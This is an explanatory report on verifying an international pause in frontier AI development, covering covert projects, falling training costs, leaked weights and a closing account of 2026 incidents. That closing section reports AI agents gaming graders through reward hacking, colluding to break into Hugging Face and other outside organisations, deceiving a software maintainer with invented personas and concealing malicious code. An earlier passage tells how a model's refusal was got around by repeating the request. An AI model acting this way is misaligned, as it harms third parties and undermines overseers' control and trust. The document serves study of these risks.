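Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but a government can keep them out of its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, even from an underground site, but whoever places them has to know roughly where the site is.

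### Finding the people

Informants can expose a project of any size. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistleblowers at the top of his list of ways to find covert projects. He suggests the American financial regulator's scheme as a model. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He adds that a treaty could offer asylum to informants and their families. This would matter most in countries where exposing a state secret can be fatal.

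Investigators could also watch the people a covert project would need to recruit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of advanced chips, and suggests checking that they have not joined a secret programme. It also suggests tracking financial transactions, since a covert project would have to buy chips, raw materials and data-centre equipment.

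Once investigators suspect a site, they need permission to enter it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which cannot refuse. Scher proposes a similar right for AI, but notes that no country has ever used the one in the convention.

Combining detection methods helps when a cheat has to evade all of them. If satellites and electricity records each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a site, together they would have a 75 per cent chance. But a cheat can often choose between hiding old chips, diverting new ones, and running forbidden training in a declared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational cheat will pick the route least likely to be detected, so the whole system is only about as effective as its coverage of that route.

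If inspectors control new chip production from the start, the hidden stock cannot grow, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors need to search for existing chips only when the agreement begins. In Gan's model, the time to respond to cheating shrinks because the number of chips keeps growing. Under Plan A, by contrast, only the number of legal chips grows.

### How fast a hidden project would move

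In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors estimates that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading labs had before the deal. This estimate can't be fully reconciled with the other figures because the author doesn't say how many chips either the project or a leading lab would have. If the project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, a leading lab would have had 15 million. If it has the median of 1.5 million, the lab would have had 45 million. The covert project in the scenario has 500,000, which is 1/400 of the world's 200 million and 1/200 of the half used for AI research.

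According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would take "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems' work on improving AI makes progress extremely fast. A reader of *AI 2040* found it puzzling that a hidden project would need so much longer than companies would without a deal. In the scenario's no-deal case, companies reach superintelligence about a year after the pause would have taken full effect.

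The authors answer that progress depends heavily on computing power. Gan assumes that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, a project with one-thirtieth of the computing power would need roughly five and a half years to do one year's work, and a project with 1/200 would need roughly 14 years. The estimate of more than a decade is therefore easier to believe if the hidden project has to match the research of the whole industry than if it has to match one leading lab.

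Another reader's figures allow a comparison with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, in which the leading company used about 4 × 10^28 operations to create a superintelligence, with its chips running at 30 per cent of their capacity. An H100-equivalent can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 30 per cent of capacity, 500,000 of them would need about eight and a half years to do the same computation, and 1.5 million would need less than three. Improvements in algorithms, which this comparison leaves out, would shorten both times. The comparison also suggests that the hidden-project scenario would be considerably more dangerous if its cheat had the median number of chips.

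A covert project could use other people's discoveries, since Plan A requires legal developers to make their research public. The plan therefore tries to slow the search for better algorithms and let legal AI improve mainly through more chips, because a covert project could not copy a data centre the way it could copy a published idea.

One author considers covert projects much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI has fully automated programming, because they would then begin with systems that could do much of their research. In the scenario, the agreement starts about a year before that point.

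### The odds of success

The author who gave the figure of 30 times less computing power also thought such a project had around a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and that the deal had about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming much weaker by then. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* quotes a figure of 48 per cent for the agreement's first ten years. Plan A's pause takes full effect in 2030, so the two figures on the deal are probably nearly the same estimate.

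The 10 per cent is compatible with the estimate of more than a decade. A typical cheat starting around 2030 would still be short of its goal in 2040, but one in ten would have reached it. The 10 per cent chance that a cheat succeeds and the 50 per cent chance that the deal collapses can't be added to give a 60 per cent chance that the plan fails, because a cheat might succeed before the deal collapsed. The 10 per cent may apply only if the deal holds, in which case the chance that the deal holds and the cheat still succeeds is closer to 5 per cent.

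Both figures are also for a covert project that a government has already decided to build, so they don't measure how likely any government is to build one. And a project that reached the level of top experts would not yet have caused a catastrophe.

If three states each ran a covert project with an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching that level undetected, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent. Independence is doubtful, because a fault in the system for tracing chips would help all three projects, as would a published discovery that made training cheaper. If a shared factor of this kind accounted for 8 of each project's 10 percentage points, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall to about 14 per cent.

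The projects would also compete for the same untraced chips, and the discovery of one would probably prompt a search for others. Few governments could assemble half a million chips in secret, so it would be a mistake to multiply the 10 per cent by the number of countries.

All of these numbers are judgements. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. In the scenario, both countries are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because people have invented better lie detectors and ways to audit AI work without exposing its secrets. Scher recommends research on lie detection but notes that scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening people.

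### A much more efficient algorithm

A reader of *AI 2040* objects that limits on large data centres may not be enough, because if researchers can publish freely, one of them may find a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. A hidden project would then need far fewer chips than anyone has assumed, and half a million would be more than enough.

Small experiments have contributed to progress. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But he adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. Researchers who wanted to build a frontier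 system would therefore have to test their ideas on larger clusters, which are easier to detect.

Another participant in the discussion replies that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That makes a sudden leap on a small cluster less likely, but the remaining progress could still include one decisive discovery.

The human brain is the best reason to think such a discovery is possible. One reader estimates that it performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what a single H100 can do. One author replies that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that finding one is very hard. The author would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into the search. The past lack of success is a good reason to expect no breakthrough in any given year, but a weaker reason to expect none during a ban that has to last for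 decades.

The reader who raised the objection wants governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, and wants the United States and China to keep officials in each other's laboratories at all times. Someone else pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and either could run it in secret. The deal would survive only if both feared losing control so much that neither wanted to use the discovery, even if the other might. Alexander accepts that an agreement between countries that do not trust each other becomes impossible once academic hardware can train a dangerous system. Plan A is therefore meant to be complete before that happens.

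### Help from legal AI systems

By the mid-2030s, Plan A would give everyone access to AI as capable as top human experts. A covert project might use this AI to make up for its shortage of researchers. According to Plan A, monitors would check how people use the AI, so the project would find it very difficult to do AI research with it unnoticed.

A cheat could avoid the monitors by stealing the weights and running the model elsewhere. Alexander describes data centres with external connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and with guards who check everyone for storage devices on the way out. These precautions would have to work at every site for years, and they wouldn't protect weights that had already been published. Scher warns that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, especially when a small model runs on consumer hardware.

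Even with a stolen model, a covert project would have far fewer chips than the legal developers, so it could run far fewer copies and test fewer ideas. The theft would matter most if a shortage of good researchers, rather than of chips, had been holding the project back. According to Scher, nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power limits frontier research.

Another commenter thinks the covert project is a distraction, because no amount of monitoring would let people keep control of millions of legal AI systems as clever as the best human experts. The commenter expects superintelligence to follow within a few years instead of fourteen.

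### What a small breach is worth under a stricter ban

Suppose a country hides 100,000 H100-equivalents until 2040. Under Plan A, they would make up 0.05 per cent of the world's stock in 2029 and a smaller share in 2040. Other countries would be running huge numbers of expert-level AI systems, so the hidden project would gain little by building a few more. It would need systems well beyond the permitted level to gain a decisive advantage.

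If governments had instead shut down AI development and dismantled the chip industry, those 100,000 chips might be the most powerful cluster in the world. A country that used them to build an expert-level system would have no rival and could gain a large military or economic lead. A strict ban therefore makes successful cheating more valuable. Enforcing it also requires detecting much smaller projects. The treaty that Scher and his colleagues at MIRI drafted would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, but satellites can miss a cluster of 1,000 even when nobody is hiding it.

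But a shutdown would also make cheating harder. The covert project would have no expert-level AI to steal and little new research to read, and its staff might face prison. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. The project would also start from weaker models if governments stopped development earlier than Plan A would pause it.

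Which ban is safer against a hidden project depends on the main danger the project poses. If the danger is that a rival country gains power, the AI allowed under a narrower ban gives other countries some protection. But a superintelligence that even expert-level AI systems could not contain would be equally deadly under either ban, so in that case the safer ban is the one that makes a breach less likely.

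Permitted AI would also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Plan A considers a collapse by 2040 about five times as likely as a covert project's success. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the growing stock of legal chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly use them to build superintelligence once the rules were gone. The AI Futures Project regards a full shutdown as a serious alternative that might be better than Plan A.

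## Measurements of leaks, spread and falling cost

The estimates for hidden projects assume that a dangerous system takes a great many chips to train. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, and a group that obtains someone else's weights can skip most of the training. Both increase the number of groups that could run a dangerous project.

Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. If methods improved enough for ten H100s to do the work of 10,000, the chips would cost about $300,000 instead of over $300 million, and many small firms could afford them.

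### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers call this fall in cost algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data. Anson Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate in 2024, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023, starting from a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each weight and each piece of data became more useful every year. They then calculated how fast this must have happened to explain why newer models did better than expected for their size.

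One estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95 per cent range as 4.5 to 14.3 months. Most people round the central estimate to a threefold fall each year.

A low loss doesn't guarantee practical skill, and most tests of skill soon become too easy to separate the best models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. It gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, chosen so that a model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The paper then estimated how much capability rises with computing power inside one family of models, and credited the rest of the improvement to better methods. According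 to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the paper's main estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold.

Aaron Scher used a more direct method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index that averages ten tests. At each level of the index, he drew a line through the models that had used less computing power than any earlier model to get there, to measure how fast the minimum fell. The weighted average of these lines is a 57-fold fall each year, which he rounds to 60, and the median is 16-fold. Taking other research into account, he expects about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

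If the cost falls by a factor r each year, a thousandfold fall takes ln(1000)/ln(r) years:

| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Capability on 38 tests | 6 times | 3.9 years |
| Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 (median) | 16 times | 2.5 years |
| Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 (weighted average) | 60 times | 1.7 years |

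### Why the estimates disagree

Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can match a capability after someone has reached it. He distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, where developers have no leader to learn from. Followers can, for example, use the leader's model to produce training data. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained on such data from their 2025 estimate, while Scher kept them because a real follower would use whatever help was available. The 2024 estimate also leaves out post-training, the refinement that follows the long first training run and has contributed much of the recent improvement.

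Scher's method is sensitive to unusual models. His trend lines for the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability range from a twofold fall each year to a 30,000-fold one. In one case, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach a level, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The difference arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of computing power for what it could do, not because training had become ten times more efficient in a week.

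A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and one of Meta's Llama models accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, which is a good reason to prefer the median. The critic also pointed out that newer developers may train their models to do well on popular tests, and that newer models often use more computing power when answering, which the training figures don't include. Even so, the two made similar predictions about how little computing power it would take to match a particular DeepSeek model a year after its release. Scher predicted a twentieth of the original amount, and the critic about a thirteenth.

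The lower estimates also have problems. According to Scher, the sixfold figure rests on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, because Ho and colleagues used only these to work out the effect of computing power. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. According to an Epoch AI newsletter reviewing the estimates, correcting this could change the result greatly in either direction. With updated data, the study's range is 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The newsletter gives a guess of around tenfold for the true figure, including post-training, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

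Other evidence is nearer the bottom of this range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, or about a three- to fourfold improvement each year. But one is a guess by Amodei, and another measures the price of running models rather than the cost of training them.

To estimate how many groups could soon build a system that already exists, catch-up is the right thing to measure, and a threefold fall per year is probably too low an estimate. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the computing power, seven and a half months later. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall about fortyfold in a year.

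*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The computing power needed for a modest fixed score on a broad test of knowledge fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Yet computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models, and the amount used for the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Better methods let many developers match older models with much less computing power, but the leaders advanced the frontier mostly by using more of it.

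### What this does to a legal limit

If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years a training run at an unchanged limit could produce a model as capable as one that originally required 9 times the limit. The multiple would be 36 if the requirement falls sixfold a year, and 3,600 if it falls sixtyfold. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the limit without knowing how fast to lower it.

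The limit of 10^25 FLOP in the American bill's proposed pause would allow much stronger models now than it would have in 2023. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so the limit would have blocked it. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been legal. It scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. By Epoch's rough estimate, GPT-5 took more than eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

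The limit on unmonitored hardware also becomes less effective as training methods improve. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 30 per cent of capacity, 16 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^23 operations a year and would need about 38 years to train a model like Kimi K2.5 with the methods of early 2026. They could do it in one year after 3.3 years of progress at the threefold rate, two years at the sixfold rate, or 11 months at the sixtyfold rate. Sixteen chips might not have enough memory for the job, but the same arithmetic applies to any cluster that inspectors ignore. Barnett thinks limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He concludes that a ban meant to last more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research.

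#### Would progress continue under a ban?

All these calculations apply past rates to a world where governments have stopped large training runs. The rates might be much lower in that world, because some of the measured progress in methods may be a by-product of growth in the largest runs. Those runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

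*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grew with the size of the training run. The older design needed 6.3 times as much computing power as the transformer in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much in runs of 3 × 10^16. Developers could therefore get larger gains from one old idea just by training bigger models. The move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 per cent of the estimated gains, on a logarithmic scale.

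If a ban removed 88 per cent of a threefold yearly improvement, measured in this way, training would get only about 1.14 times cheaper each year, and a thousandfold fall in cost would take 52 years instead of 6.3. This is an extreme case. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the 88 per cent comes from extending their results to runs 100,000 times larger. They did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch notes in its newsletter that capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training runs, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A ban on large runs would not stop people from improving their data.

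A ban on research would slow progress further. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that making such research illegal would deter almost all scientists, and that the rest would make slower progress without funding or colleagues. Once followers had caught up with the last legal model, they would also have no better one to learn from. But these effects depend on people doing the research, so interviewing scientists and forbidding publication will achieve much less if existing AI systems can do it. Developers can also get more out of an existing model by letting it work longer on each question, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

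### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models show how fast capabilities have spread, since anyone can download them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months. By the first, more lenient method, the average lag between January 2023 and October 2025 was three months.

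The true gap is probably wider. Companies don't always release their most capable closed models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's figure of four months, the gap would be nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use open models through outside services that may not run them properly, which would make the gap look too large.

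In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in computer hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no defenders, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

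Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Half a year can still be a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result can't be applied to other skills and doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April.

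These figures measure how long developers take to reach a level someone else has already reached, often with help from the leader's published findings or its model's answers. They don't measure the ability to advance the frontier. If the leaders stopped, open-weight developers might catch up within months, but the lag doesn't indicate how fast they would advance after that. They would probably slow down once they had little left to learn from the leaders, as the follower does in Gan's model, especially if they also had fewer chips.

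A short lag also doesn't mean that small groups can build these models. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million and, running at 30 per cent of capacity, would need more than seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5. These figures exclude salaries, electricity, experiments and failed attempts. Many companies and most governments could find that much money, but far fewer have the necessary staff.

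### Stolen weights

A thief could get a frontier model immediately instead of waiting for an open model to match it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker could obtain a developer's weights. It also describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

The attackers' tools have improved since then. AISI says the jump in AI hacking ability in April 2026 was among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. Defenders can use the same systems, but they have to protect every copy of the weights, and developers spread copies across many chips during training and save many intermediate versions. Barnett adds that the developer might secretly keep a copy, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider.

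The weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, which an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second can carry in a little over two hours. Plan A would have to limit a data centre's outgoing connection to about 25 kilobits a second, slower than an old dial-up modem, for the same transfer to take ten years. Even that might not prevent theft, because a thief could compress the weights first. Barnett cites research by Brown and colleagues (2026) on this method. Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size would reduce the ten years to one.

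A government also can't easily undo a theft. Even if every copy of a model has been deleted, no one has found a way to prove this to other countries. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of a dangerous model would be far easier than containing it afterwards.

The spread of open models has reduced what a thief gains, since stealing a model six months ahead of the best open one gives about six months' advantage. The gain is larger if the company has been holding back a much more capable model, which is also when theft would be most dangerous.

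### Copying a model through its answers

A group can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training a second model on the first one's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch's newsletter describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer weights and took only 3 per cent of the computing power to train. The 3 per cent excludes the computing power that somebody else had already used to train the original.

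Distillation is therefore a good way to catch up, but it does little to help a group reach a level that nobody has reached before, because it transfers abilities that the larger model already has. Epoch's newsletter suggests that distillation may partly explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and with less computing power, without establishing how much it contributed.

A company can try to prevent copying by refusing access. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude, for example. But a company can't easily tell customers who want answers from customers who want training data, and once a model's weights are public, no one can withdraw access. Publishing research slowed the labs down in Gan's racing model, but publishing weights lets outsiders collect as many of a model's answers as they like to train their own models.

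### Training spread over many sites

Most large training runs take place in a few big data centres because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If developers can reduce the data exchanged enough, they could train one model on many small clusters linked by the internet. Barnett reports that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on how to do this efficiently.

Such methods could get around a rule that counts chips at each site. About 39 clusters of 16 H100s, each just small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft, could together train a model like Kimi K2.5 in a year. The clusters would cost around $20 million. This assumes that splitting up the work wastes no computing power and that each cluster has enough memory for its part, so a real project would need more.

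Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller ones. They could also ask internet providers to look for regular exchanges of data between sites, although Barnett expects that a competent project might disguise them. Splitting a project across sites would make it easier to hide but would not necessarily increase the number of projects, since 39 sites with one owner count as one project.

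### What a leaked model makes possible

Running a leaked model takes very little hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights fits on 13 of them, which cost about $400,000. That is fewer than the 16 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Compressed or smaller models need less hardware. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

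Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI says that anyone who can alter the weights can often reverse this training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without altering the weights, by repeating the request a few times. A company can monitor users and ban abusers only while it controls access to the model.

If a model is dangerous when a criminal uses it, thousands of people may be able to misuse it after a leak. In October 2026, Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

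Using the weights to build a stronger model is much harder, because it still takes computing power and skilled staff. If progress at the frontier continues to depend mostly on scale, the work will require many thousands of chips. A leak would then create many users but only a few new frontier projects, most of them in states and companies that already had the hardware.

That would change if the leaked model could do AI research. Barnett points out that such a model could find better methods just by running, without a large training run that inspectors might notice. A group with 13 chips could run only a few copies and would have little computing power for experiments, so its progress would be slow. But if the weights were public, governments would have to watch every cluster able to run the model, including thousands that a ban on frontier training did not need to cover.

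## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of outside organisations during tests by the companies or their contractors. The four companies count as unrestricted projects because no enforced limit applied to them. The incidents give some evidence about two assumptions that otherwise rest mostly on argument: that one project can seriously harm people outside it, and that projects fail independently.

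### The breach of Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent was a copy of a model that could run commands by itself, and OpenAI meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

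*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work of finding a way to cheat, and appointed coordinators. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

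The agents were looking for information about the program that would mark their work. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed the program would read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands there. According to OpenAI, it took them under 13 hours to go from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories.

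A single project therefore did serious harm to a company that had no part in the test, though the damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal data and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models that the public downloads. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many other organisations.

### What stopped it

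At about half past one in the morning on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was not a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, and the company used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of over 17,000 entries.

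OpenAI took another week to discover that its agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network, where agents had continued to break into internal systems. Investigators then found credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

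OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In May, its agents began leaving notes for one another during training, and by the end of the month an internal team had seen some of them doing this and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged the same kind of activity, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. It repaired the store and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

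OpenAI also stresses that the test left out the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, adding those products' instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the test. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from ordinary customers' agents. The result is less reassuring about unrestricted projects, because developers have to test new models before they know which safeguards work, and a careless developer might never add them.

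### One contractor, several companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all six to test environments run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI companies. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

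In four of the runs, the fictional company Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

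Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' aims, since the models had reason to think everything they found was part of the exercise. That explanation is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that its target was real but carried on. The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected anything.

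Other companies then reported similar incidents. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, separately from the Hugging Face breach, one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, again because a fictional target shared the site's name and the internet connection was open by mistake. Meta said in early August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular told NPR (2026) that the Meta incident was of the same kind as Anthropic's. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test by Irregular, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes on his blog.

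Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents disclosed by then to one problem in a single test scenario. The scenario's fictional company had the same name as a real domain, which models from several of Irregular's customers attacked. But Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and only one of them fits this account. Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins later, so Irregular's explanation does not establish that they had the same cause. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

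ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face breach or in an incident involving the Chinese model Kimi. The agents in the Hugging Face case also had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, whereas Irregular's environment had left internet access open.

### The British institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident of AISI's own in late July, during a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

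AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents therefore did not escape. But their instructions did not authorise them to act against real people, and AISI had not expected them to.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

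AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says the margin of safety was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would have stopped a more capable agent.

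### Did the projects fail independently?

If four companies each had an independent one-in-ten chance of an incident like those in Irregular's tests, the chance of all four having one would be one in 10,000. If the incidents instead depended on a fault at a contractor that all four used, that chance could be as high as one in ten. The incidents in Irregular's tests had a common cause like this, since one badly chosen name led models from different companies to attack the same website.

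However, companies can remove this cause by fixing the test environment or hiring different contractors. It also matters little for a covert project, which probably wouldn't send its models to an outside firm.

Similar training methods are a more lasting common cause. OpenAI says that all current frontier models engage in reward hacking, getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. It found that its agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting round the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. Difficult or impossible tasks made it worse. AISI also reports that faulty instructions suggested to some of its agents that the task had no permitted solution, although others broke the rules when they could have solved it properly. A covert project that used the same training methods would probably produce models with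 the same tendency.

The tendency varies between models. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. This was one small test, but it suggests that developers using similar methods can produce models with quite different risks. Copies of one model behave much more alike. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

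One failure can also lead directly to another. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. At OpenAI, a different internal model found material left over from the earlier break-ins and used it to regain administrator control on 19 July. The AISI case shows that the kind of spread Clymer and colleagues describe can also cross from one company's model to another's. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison, thinks personal AI agents connected through email and shared documents would give a computer worm everything it needs to spread.

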